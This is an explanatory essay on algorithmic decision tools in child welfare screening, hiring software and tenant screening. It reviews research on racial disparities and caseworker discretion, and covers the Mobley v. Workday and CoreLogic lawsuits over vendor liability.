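Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table uses the corrected figures for reports on which staff had discretion. The last row is calculated from the counts in the extended analysis.

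| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The original study had put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it, so the main finding held. The result on accuracy reversed, with the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

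The third row is based on a rule that nobody proposed, under which the county would investigate 58% of all children, many more than it does. The fourth row uses the county's own threshold for mandatory investigation, and the gap is smaller but still wider than the one staff produced. The first row shows that staff had almost the same gap before they saw any scores, so they may have kept it small mainly by continuing to use their own judgment, not by spotting and undoing bias in the tool.

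In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the tool-only comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Two of the three helped design the tool. They compare reports from before and after its launch, covering 2010 to 2020, and find that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%.

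Both studies can be right, since one compares the tool with staff and the other compares staff with and without the tool. The two studies' estimates for staff before and after the launch do differ, perhaps because Rittenhouse and colleagues cover many more years. Their result also complicates the case for discretion, because the gap narrowed mostly among high-scoring families, whom the default covers. Before the launch, staff had investigated high-scoring Black families more readily than high-scoring White ones, and a default that treated both alike probably led staff to investigate more of the White families. On this evidence, staff discretion kept the tool's full gap from reaching families, but it had also produced a gap of its own, which the default reduced.

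### A randomised trial without a default

In comparisons over time, other changes can look like effects of a tool. In the Stanford evaluation that the county commissioned, the share of investigated neglect reports that led to an open case fell by 20% after the launch, but it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect.

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this in *Better Together?* by running a randomised trial in a Colorado county with a similar tool from Vaithianathan's research centre. Teams of about six workers in the county meet each weekday morning to review new reports. The trial covered 4,681 reports, and the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal on only a randomly chosen part of them. No score triggered a default, and use of the tool was optional, but the teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

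Among children whose teams had access to the score, the rate of hospital treatment for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, which implies that it went from about 21% to 15%. These teams did not investigate more families overall. The difference in harm between Black children and others halved, and teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children.

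The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they did not achieve this by following the scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score helped by summarizing the family's history, which let the teams spend more of their discussion on the new allegation, on which adult had custody, and on every child in the report. Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score, much like Allegheny's default, and concluded that it would probably not help. The high-scoring children whom workers had chosen not to investigate mostly came to little harm.

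The trial is the best evidence that such a tool can help children, but only about 4% of the children involved with the Colorado agency were Black, so its racial findings may not apply in Pittsburgh. The same workers also handled reports both with and without scores. If they learned habits from the tool and applied them to reports without scores, the trial understates the tool's effect.

Other studies differ on how closely staff follow such scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and noticed extreme ones, but rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on a family's past and did not account for context. By contrast, supervisors in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton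 County responded to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that access to the score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and fewer later reports of maltreatment, with no sign that racial gaps widened.

### What let staff depart from the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions let Allegheny's screeners resist wrong scores. The screeners could still open the original records, which were correct even while the tool misread them, and they had time to do so. They also had the authority to disagree with the tool and had learned the job before it existed. The study didn't vary these conditions separately, so the list is based on its analysis and on conversations with county staff.

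The evidence is strongest for access to other information. The screeners' corrections are hard to explain without it, and the Colorado teams improved by paying more attention to facts the score left out. Time may matter less than it seems, or at least other people can make up for a lack of it. The Colorado teams decide within minutes, but one member searches the records while another takes notes.

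Screeners in Allegheny County were allowed to disagree with the tool, but those interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022 said they felt pressure to follow it and were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it, according to the county's summary. They didn't know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly altered details to find out. The county has since promised better training and feedback on overrides.

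The doctors who chose patients for care management had records and formal authority, as Allegheny's screeners do, yet they barely corrected a ranking based on cost. One difference is that screeners must make a decision on every report. A doctor could pass over a patient in the middle of the ranking without ever deciding to, and a clinician can dismiss an alert in seconds, but a screener has a particular child's file open and must recommend a visit or close the case. The defaults weaken this protection because accepting the answer already on the screen takes less work than writing a reason to reject it.

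The evidence on wrong scores comes from the tool's first 17 months, when all the screeners had previously worked without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would be as ready to disagree with its scores. The tool has been in use for ten years, and screeners who joined after 2016 have used it since they started.

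## Hiring platforms and the Workday lawsuit

A call screener in Allegheny County opens a file on every report, but a recruiter with several hundred applications for one job rarely reads them all. The software that sorts the applications therefore strongly influences whom she considers.

Suppose 400 people apply for a billing job at a hospital. The form asks whether they are allowed to work in the country and whether they hold a billing certificate, and the software turns away the 100 who answer no to either question. The recruiter sets a filter for recent experience, which hides another 120. The software scores the remaining 180 applications on how well they match the job posting and lists the highest first. The recruiter reads the top 40, interviews eight people and hires one. When she closes the vacancy, the software emails a rejection to everyone else.

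She has read a tenth of the applications. The 140 people she never reached had met every requirement the hospital set. Neither she nor any rule decided against them, but they got the email because rejection was the default.

Employers and vendors share control over these steps. Products differ, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Feature | What it does | Employer sets | Vendor sets |
|---|---|---|---|
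| Knockout question | Ends an application after a disqualifying answer | The question and the answer | Little beyond the form |
| Filter | Hides applications that lack a required item | The requirement | How the software reads a CV |
| Match score | Estimates how well an applicant fits the job | The job posting, and whether to use the score | The model and its training data |
| Ranked list | Puts the highest scores first | How far down recruiters read | The order, if it follows the vendor's score |
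| Automatic rejection | Sends a rejection without human review | Whether to use it, and for which applicants | Which events can trigger it |

Even a filter depends partly on the vendor. The employer may require two years of experience, but the vendor decides how the software works out dates from a CV and how it treats a year of parental leave.

### Rules that employers write themselves

Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,000 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. More than 90% of employers with recruitment software used it to filter or rank candidates. Nearly half of the companies filtered out people who had been out of work for more than six months. Recruiters never saw these applications, so they had no chance to ask about the gap and learn, for example, that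 an applicant had been ill or caring for a parent.

In the survey, 88% of the executives agreed that their process screened out qualified people for high-skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% said the same about middle-skilled jobs. These percentages don't show how many good applicants each employer lost, but they suggest that employers keep such filters despite knowing about the mistakes, perhaps because nobody complains about a candidate the company didn't see.

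Some rules are also illegal. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The agency said one of them applied twice, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview only with the more recent date. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations.

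If the EEOC was right, responsibility in that case is easy to trace, because someone at the employer chose two ages. The applicant's experiment worked because the rule depended on a single field. A similar pattern would be much harder to find in a match score that a vendor's model calculates from a whole CV.

### Deciding what a good candidate is

A model that predicts good candidates needs examples of them, so someone has to choose a target variable, the measure of who counts as good. It might be whom recruiters hired, how managers rated new staff, or how long people stayed. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns which candidates recruiters liked, and they may not be the ones who did the job well.

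*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) follows the development of one hiring tool at a large international organisation over two years. The developers wanted to keep the hiring staff out of the process because they expected data to predict who would succeed more reliably than experts could. But a tool that left out what the staff knew risked being useless to them. The developers alternated between excluding that knowledge and including it, and the work made both groups reconsider the basis for what they believed about candidates. They ended up combining the model with the staff's judgment.

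This was a direct negotiation, and the hiring staff influenced the definition of a good candidate before the tool scored anyone. A company that subscribes to a finished product may have no chance to negotiate like this. It can still write its own job postings and ignore the scores, but the vendor has already decided what the model learned from. The study covers a single organisation, so it shows that hiring staff can share in these decisions, but not how often they do.

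### When many employers use the same tool

Suppose ten employers each screen out half of the qualified applicants for similar jobs. If they judge independently, a qualified applicant who applies to all ten has about a one in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all of them (0.5¹⁰). If all ten use the same score and the same cutoff, the chance is one in two. If they split among three vendors whose scores are unrelated, it is one in eight.

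Every employer in this example rejects half of its qualified applicants in all three situations, so an employer that checks its own records would see nothing unusual, even if the other nine were rejecting the same people. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found a related problem for employers. In their model, a shared algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own judgment and still leave the firms with worse hires overall, because they no longer make different mistakes.

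In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues measured how far the mistakes of commercial AI systems overlap. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they repeatedly found cases that every available system got wrong. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. These systems came from competing companies, so one vendor's model, used by many customers, could be expected to produce at least as much overlap. But none of the datasets consisted of job applications, and the overlap could be smaller in hiring because a match score compares an applicant with a particular posting, so the same CV can score low for one job and high for another.

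Employers that use the same vendor won't necessarily reject the same applicants. How much their rejections overlap depends on how much of the score comes from the vendor's model and how much from each employer's posting, settings and data. The parties in *Mobley v. Workday* have argued about this for almost four years.

### The complaint against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which sells human resources software, but he did not sue any of the employers that had rejected him. He alleged that employers using Workday's screening tool had turned down all of his 80 to 100 applications, and that the tool let those employers apply "discriminatory and subjective judgments" (Law and the Workplace, 2024).

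Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to rewrite it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that the complaint did not support treating Workday as an employment agency or as the employers' agent, and did not identify a specific practice that caused a disparity. If customers apply their own biased judgments through a tool, it isn't obvious what the vendor has done wrong.

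The new complaint focused on what Workday's software did. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the EEOC's brief supporting Mobley, which compared screening tools to tax software. Federal tax rules can treat tax software as a tax preparer if it gives more than "mere mechanical assistance".

The agency has since changed its position. It removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. These cases challenge practices that look neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley's remaining claims are of this kind. Applicants who want to challenge a hiring tool on these grounds now depend mainly on private lawsuits and state law.

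### Taking part in the decision

Federal discrimination law applies to employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. On 12 July 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

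Under the judge's test, a vendor is not an agent if its software applies the employer's criteria "in a rote way". She gave the example of an employer that sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did take part, because they recommended some candidates and rejected others. By the same reasoning, a company that had only sold iTutorGroup its application form would not have been liable for the age limits.

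Judge Lin supported the test with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless they knew about the screening. If the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination against thousands of applicants. Lin also pointed to an older case in which an outside administrator was liable as an agent for calculating retirement benefits in a way that favoured men. She saw no reason why it should have escaped liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

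I find this part of the ruling persuasive. It matters little to the applicant whether a person or a program screens applications for an employer, and a rule that treated the two differently would reward employers for automating.

The ruling did not establish that Workday's software had rejected Mobley, because at this stage a judge assumes that plausible factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint gave no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, since it screens applicants but doesn't find them.

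Two of the facts the judge relied on look weaker as evidence than they did as allegations. One was timing. Mobley applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application. But a knockout question, which automatically rejects applicants who give a disqualifying answer, can also produce an instant rejection. In that case the employer would have set the rule, so the timing doesn't establish whose criterion was applied.

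The other was the number of rejections. Judge Lin called Workday the "common denominator" in more than 100 of them, and compared Mobley's record to 100 similar applicants all failing at one employer. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures for 2024 that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness's testimony. People submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday that year and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance on each application would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. For someone with a 2% chance on each, it would be about 1 in 8. Without knowing how applicants like Mobley usually fare, it's hard to tell whether a tool is biased or the applicant was unlucky or badly matched to the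 jobs. His record was a good reason to let the case continue, but the applicants need much better evidence to win it.

### The age collective and the 1.1 billion applications

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet this last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them, and either the employer received that result or the system rejected them automatically.

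The order describes a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's documents, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Employers can turn it on or off. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, and that its AI can't reject an applicant unless the employer participates in some way. Judge Lin replied that taking part in a decision is broader than making it alone, so someone who received a "low" score could qualify even if a recruiter sent the rejection.

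She left open whether a "good" score also counts as a refusal to recommend, which could affect many people. If recruiters interview only "strong" candidates, a "good" score works as a rejection, and the employer has set that threshold by deciding which scores to consider.

Workday also objected that employers use the tools differently. Judge Lin reasoned that whether the AI disadvantages older applicants was a question common to all of them, however much weight each employer gave the result. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who sought only a change in Workday's practices didn't have to prove that they would otherwise have got the job.

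The order is also the source of a figure that is often repeated in different forms. Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" during the period, and warned that hundreds of millions of people might join the case. Some accounts, including a law review essay by Chang, say Workday processed that many applications. The order uses "rejected", but the figure includes applications that recruiters turned down themselves at companies that had switched the AI features off. It also counts applications rather than people. Judge Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits of the group she had defined. Her ruling was preliminary. Its only direct effect was that applicants would receive notice of the case, and Workday could later ask her to break up the group.

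That July she extended the group to people whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform. She postponed deciding whether HiredScore's algorithms worked differently, and told Workday to identify the customers that used them.

### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026, Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. It also argued that an earlier ruling to the contrary had depended on judges deferring to the EEOC, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Judge Lin disagreed that the ruling had depended on such deference. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately because an appeal would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective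 Lawsuit* (2026).

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case to California law. The state's anti-discrimination statute can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants, without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

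The June ruling also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, continue with a disability claim. In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the tools took account of interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment (HR Dive, 2026). Many employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey deliberately screened out people with similar gaps. Under Judge Lin's test, a vendor that applies an employer's six-month filter is only carrying out the employer's rule, but a vendor whose model has learned to mark people down for the same gap has taken part in the decision. Applicants would receive the same email in both cases, so they could not tell from it whom to sue.

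Workday says its tools "do not make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. No ruling so far has found that the tools discriminate.

### Who holds the evidence

To prove a disparate impact, the applicants need to compare how the tools treated people of different ages, races and sexes. Two rulings have made this harder. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it. The court also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that this data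 belongs to the employers, who keep it in separate accounts that Workday isn't free to open.

Each ruling may be legally sound, but together they make it hard for the applicants to get evidence. Workday's tests of its software are privileged, and the outcome data belongs to hundreds of employers that are not defendants. Even with a court's help, the applicants have much less data than Obermeyer and colleagues had on the care management tool.

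In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

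Evidence about who was scored is lacking partly because of who keeps the records. In 2025 Workday told the court that it could see which customers had turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's score. The objection is still serious, because an applicant has no claim about these features if the company never used them and a recruiter rejected the applicant after reading the whole application.

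Another of Workday's arguments concerns repeated rejection through a shared vendor. In their declarations, the plaintiffs describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and almost 500 that had not. Workday says that employers in both groups either rejected the plaintiffs or did not respond. If these counts are right, fewer than one in five of the employers had a disputed feature turned on, and the rest used Workday's application form without one. That seriously weakens the idea that Workday's scoring explains the repeated rejections.

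The features could still have had a large effect despite the similar outcomes, because most applications fail anyway. Suppose an older applicant gets five interviews per 100 applications from employers without the tool and two per 100 from employers with it. The tool has cut her chances by more than half, but she sees only the difference between 95 rejections and 98. A useful comparison would also need the rates for younger applicants, which requires data the court has left with the employers.

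### Control over a tool the employer cannot inspect

Workday's main defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that they "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process", and in its November filings it describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. The filings concern three features called Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them.

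Treating a vendor as the employer's agent also raises a legal difficulty. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A recruiter can tell a human assistant how to sort applications and watch her do it. The less an employer can see or change about how a vendor's model produces its scores, the stronger the vendor's argument that it is an independent contractor rather than an agent. If it is, federal discrimination law might not apply to it.

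Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that control doesn't require directing every step. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment, and a right to control persists even if nobody uses it. Employers have handed over the moment-to-moment screening, but they can still end Workday's contract, turn features off or change their settings, audit the results and overrule individual scores. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and argues that it satisfies agency law's control requirement.

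In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the employer keeps formal authority, which is enough to make the vendor its agent, but gives up much of the real authority, which is why the vendor's liability matters. Chang argues that the settings Workday cites to show that customers are in charge also show that Workday works under their control. To rebut this, Workday has to show that its customers delegated nothing important to it, which it tries to do by claiming that recruiters make every decision.

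I think Chang is right about the law of control but overstates how much is settled. Judge Lin has not applied the *Restatement*'s requirements. She asked whether employers had delegated a traditional function. She mentioned that customers were not alleged to have tight control over the tools, but only to explain why suing Workday would not duplicate a suit against them. The premise that employers can't inspect the decision rules comes from the plaintiffs' complaint. Chang also finds strong evidence in the agreement between Judge Lin's order, the plaintiffs' latest complaint and a California regulation of October 2025 that defines an employer's agent in similar terms. But the regulation and the complaint both came after her order, and the plaintiffs had every reason to use her language, so the three are hardly independent.

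Chang distinguishes tools from agents by their "decisional weight". A vendor that supplies a database without scores has none, while one whose software rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them has a great deal. Recommendations fall in between. If recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, Chang would treat the recommendation as the vendor's decision. European law takes a similar approach to credit scores, and the CoreLogic case about tenant screening also depended on how the vendor's role related to its customer's settings.

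This test fits the evidence from child welfare and care management, where the formal right to override a score was a poor guide to how often staff used it. But the test creates a problem for the people suing Workday, because whether recruiters follow a score varies by employer, and perhaps by recruiter. One company may interview only "strong" matches while another ignores the labels. Under Chang's test, the same vendor with the same model would be an agent of the first company but not of the second.

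Workday makes almost the same argument when it says that a court could judge agency only job by job. In 2025 Judge Lin avoided the problem by treating the disadvantage in the scores as the common injury, whatever employers did with those scores. She also said that Workday could return with evidence that its system doesn't work uniformly, and she will hear the two motions on 9 March 2027.

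## Tenant screening: the landlord's settings and the CoreLogic ruling

The Workday lawsuit has not reached trial, so no court has heard full evidence about how that vendor and its customers share control. A tenant screening case went through a ten-day trial and an appeal, and its record shows in detail who made which choices.

Carmen Arroyo lived in a one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut. In 2015 an accident left her son Mikhail with a severe brain injury, unable to walk, talk or care for himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and she applied to move with him into a larger apartment in the same building. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked his background with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. CrimSAFE found a criminal record, and the on-site manager told Arroyo that her son's application had failed.

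The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from 2014, according to the U.S. Second Circuit Court of Appeals' 2026 ruling in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* and the briefs in the case. Arroyo didn't learn this until December 2016. A Pennsylvania court withdrew the charge in April 2017, after she sent the court Mikhail's medical history. WinnResidential accepted him that June, 14 months after turning him down.

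CrimSAFE compares applicants' records with a set of rules, much like the filters on a hiring platform. It doesn't predict anything or give applicants a score, so the outcome depends on who wrote the rules and who can see the records themselves.

### Three layers of choice

CoreLogic's database holds more than half a billion records from over 800 jurisdictions. The company sorts them into 36 types of offence, largely following the FBI's categories. These types form the rows of a grid that landlords fill in, with four columns for felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each of the 144 cells, the landlord enters a "lookback period", the number of years for which that kind of record counts against an applicant. The period can be 0 to 99 years for convictions and 0 to 7 years for charges.

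According to CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions' appeal brief (2024), WinnResidential had chosen a three-year lookback period for pending theft charges. If it had chosen one year, CrimSAFE would probably have filtered out Mikhail's charge, and nobody in Windham would have known about it.

| Choice | Who made it | In Mikhail's case |
|---|---|---|
| Which offences share a category | CoreLogic | Shoplifting counted as theft |
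| Longest lookback period on offer | CoreLogic | Seven years for charges |
| Lookback period in use | WinnResidential's management | Three years for pending theft charges |
| Who can open the full record | WinnResidential's management | Executives, but not on-site staff |
| What to tell the applicant | On-site manager | That he had been turned down |

The choices in the first two rows limit those in the third. CoreLogic puts some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, though it concedes that these accidents have nothing to do with whether someone will be a suitable tenant. A landlord who wants to exclude vandals must therefore also exclude people who had those accidents. When a court file contains several dates, CoreLogic also decides which one determines the record's age.

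Even so, CrimSAFE filters out most records before a landlord sees them. In 2018 CoreLogic's database held 27,688 records for WinnResidential's applicants, and CrimSAFE reported 1,568 of them, about 6%. CoreLogic argues that the product therefore helps people get housing, which is plausible if leasing agents would otherwise see every old conviction and reject the applicant. But the design also left the person handling Mikhail's application unable to see how minor his record was.

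### The head office that trusted the report

The on-site manager typed in Mikhail's details and almost instantly got the result "Record(s) Found". The result came with an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records", but she couldn't see any records. She gave Arroyo a sticky note with CoreLogic's phone number.

WinnResidential, not CoreLogic, had kept the details from her. According to the trial findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), every new user gets full access by default. WinnResidential's executives had unticked a box to remove that access from on-site staff, because they feared that leasing commissions would influence staff decisions. The worry is reasonable, but the arrangement protects applicants only if someone more senior reads the record. Arroyo's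 case reached WinnResidential's vice presidents, but according to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023), nobody at the company opened the full report to reconsider the case.

When Arroyo complained to the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings. It said it had hired a company to do the checks and based its decisions on "trust in the results". The Connecticut district court noted that this conflicted with testimony that the company could get the details.

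Much of the authority in this case had moved from the building's manager to the landlord's head office, rather than to the vendor. The head office set the rule and kept the facts from the manager, but did not look at them itself, although it could have. In Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever is informed has real authority, but nobody at WinnResidential was informed about Mikhail, so the company in effect decided his application by a number in a grid. Allegheny County's call screeners could catch wrong scores because they had read the family's records, an opportunity the manager in Windham did not have.

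WinnResidential had also received a recent warning about its settings. On 4 April 2016 the federal housing department advised landlords that they could not justify excluding people for arrests that had not led to convictions. CoreLogic emailed this guidance to its customers on 15 April and told them to consult their lawyers. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the legal department. Ten days later, CrimSAFE flagged Mikhail's pending charge under the company's existing rule.

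Arroyo also could not get Mikhail's file from the vendor, CoreLogic. Its staff said they needed a power of attorney, which he no longer had the mental capacity to grant. They later agreed to accept the certificate showing that a court had put her in charge of his affairs, but her copies lacked a visible seal. The trial judge awarded Mikhail $4,000 for the months in which CoreLogic had demanded a power of attorney he could not grant, but the Second Circuit reversed the award because Arroyo never sent a valid certificate.

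WinnResidential settled the state complaint for $50,000 and agreed to train its staff in fair housing law. Because that complaint concerned Mikhail's disability, the company didn't have to defend the three-year rule against a claim of racial discrimination.

### Why CoreLogic won

In 2018 Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group that had helped her, sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act. The act makes it illegal to refuse to rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, because of race or national origin. The plaintiffs argued that CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Black and Latino applicants, who are overrepresented in criminal records. Judge Vanessa Bryant ruled after the trial that the act did not apply to CoreLogic, because landlords decided which records mattered and whom to accept.

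On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning but reached the same result. It held that the act does not exclude any class of defendant. Courts have applied the act to banks, insurers, estate agents and local governments, so a screening company can be liable even though it is not the landlord.

The plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant caused the denial. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026) points out that this means legal causation, not merely factual causation. CoreLogic's report was plainly part of what happened to Mikhail. But under a 2017 Supreme Court decision, the harm must follow directly, at the "first step" after the company's conduct, and it is not enough that the company could foresee it.

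The judges found that WinnResidential made several decisions after CoreLogic supplied the software and before the denial. The landlord configured the search, restricted access to the records, chose the message to staff and decided what to do with the result. The judges also rejected the argument that CoreLogic should have stopped landlords from screening for charges without convictions, because federal law allows companies to report charges for up to seven years.

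The plaintiffs also relied on "cat's paw" cases, in which an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's complaints lead an unbiased manager to fire someone. The court said this theory requires a decision-maker who acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else. WinnResidential had applied its own policy, using accurate information it had asked for.

The three-year rule was WinnResidential's, which is a better reason for treating CoreLogic differently from WinnResidential than the number of steps between CoreLogic's conduct and the harm. That number depends on where the count begins. The court started from CoreLogic's supply of the platform, and WinnResidential had been using the company's screening products since 2008. But CoreLogic's software also searched for Mikhail on 26 April 2016, found his charge, classified it and reported it, and the next event was the denial. If the count begins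 with what the software did that day, the harm came at the first step.

The ruling also does not protect vendors in general. The Second Circuit treated causation as a question of fact and asked only whether Judge Bryant had made a clear error, so different evidence about another product could lead to a different result. Neither court decided whether CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Latino applicants. The claim about Black applicants failed because the Second Circuit held that the Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue.

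### The case for holding the vendor liable

The plaintiffs compared CoreLogic to a property manager. Since the 1970s, courts have held managers liable for turning away Black tenants on an owner's instructions, and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center saw no reason to treat an automated system differently. On this view, anyone who carries out a discriminatory rule is responsible, no matter who wrote it. A landlord's power to override the result doesn't solve the problem, since an applicant with an adverse report has to persuade someone to make an exception.

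CoreLogic's marketing gives this argument some support. In August 2015 the company described CrimSAFE as delivering "an accept/decline leasing decision" to a landlord's staff. The plaintiffs' brief quotes trial testimony that "records found" was "a soft way of saying 'you're declined.'" Judge Bryant gave more weight to newer materials and to CoreLogic's training, which taught staff to consult the landlord's own policies. She also reasoned that "Record(s) Found" had to mean something other than "decline", because the credit results beside the criminal results used that word. Her reading of the screen is fair, but a manager who cannot open the record has little information besides the message.

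Judge Bryant found that CoreLogic gave landlords no recommendations about their settings. Her findings also describe a January 2019 summary for WinnResidential, in which CoreLogic listed the landlord's settings and suggested that WinnResidential "possibly increase" them if it had problems with crime. The summary came too late to affect Mikhail, but it makes CoreLogic look less neutral than her conclusion implies.

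The federal government supported the plaintiffs on the law but took no position on who should win the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed with the appeals court in November 2023, compared screening companies to home insurers. Courts have held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing cover, because lenders won't give a mortgage without it. The fact that lenders could drop that requirement doesn't protect the insurer. The government argued that a clean screening report has become a similar condition for renting.

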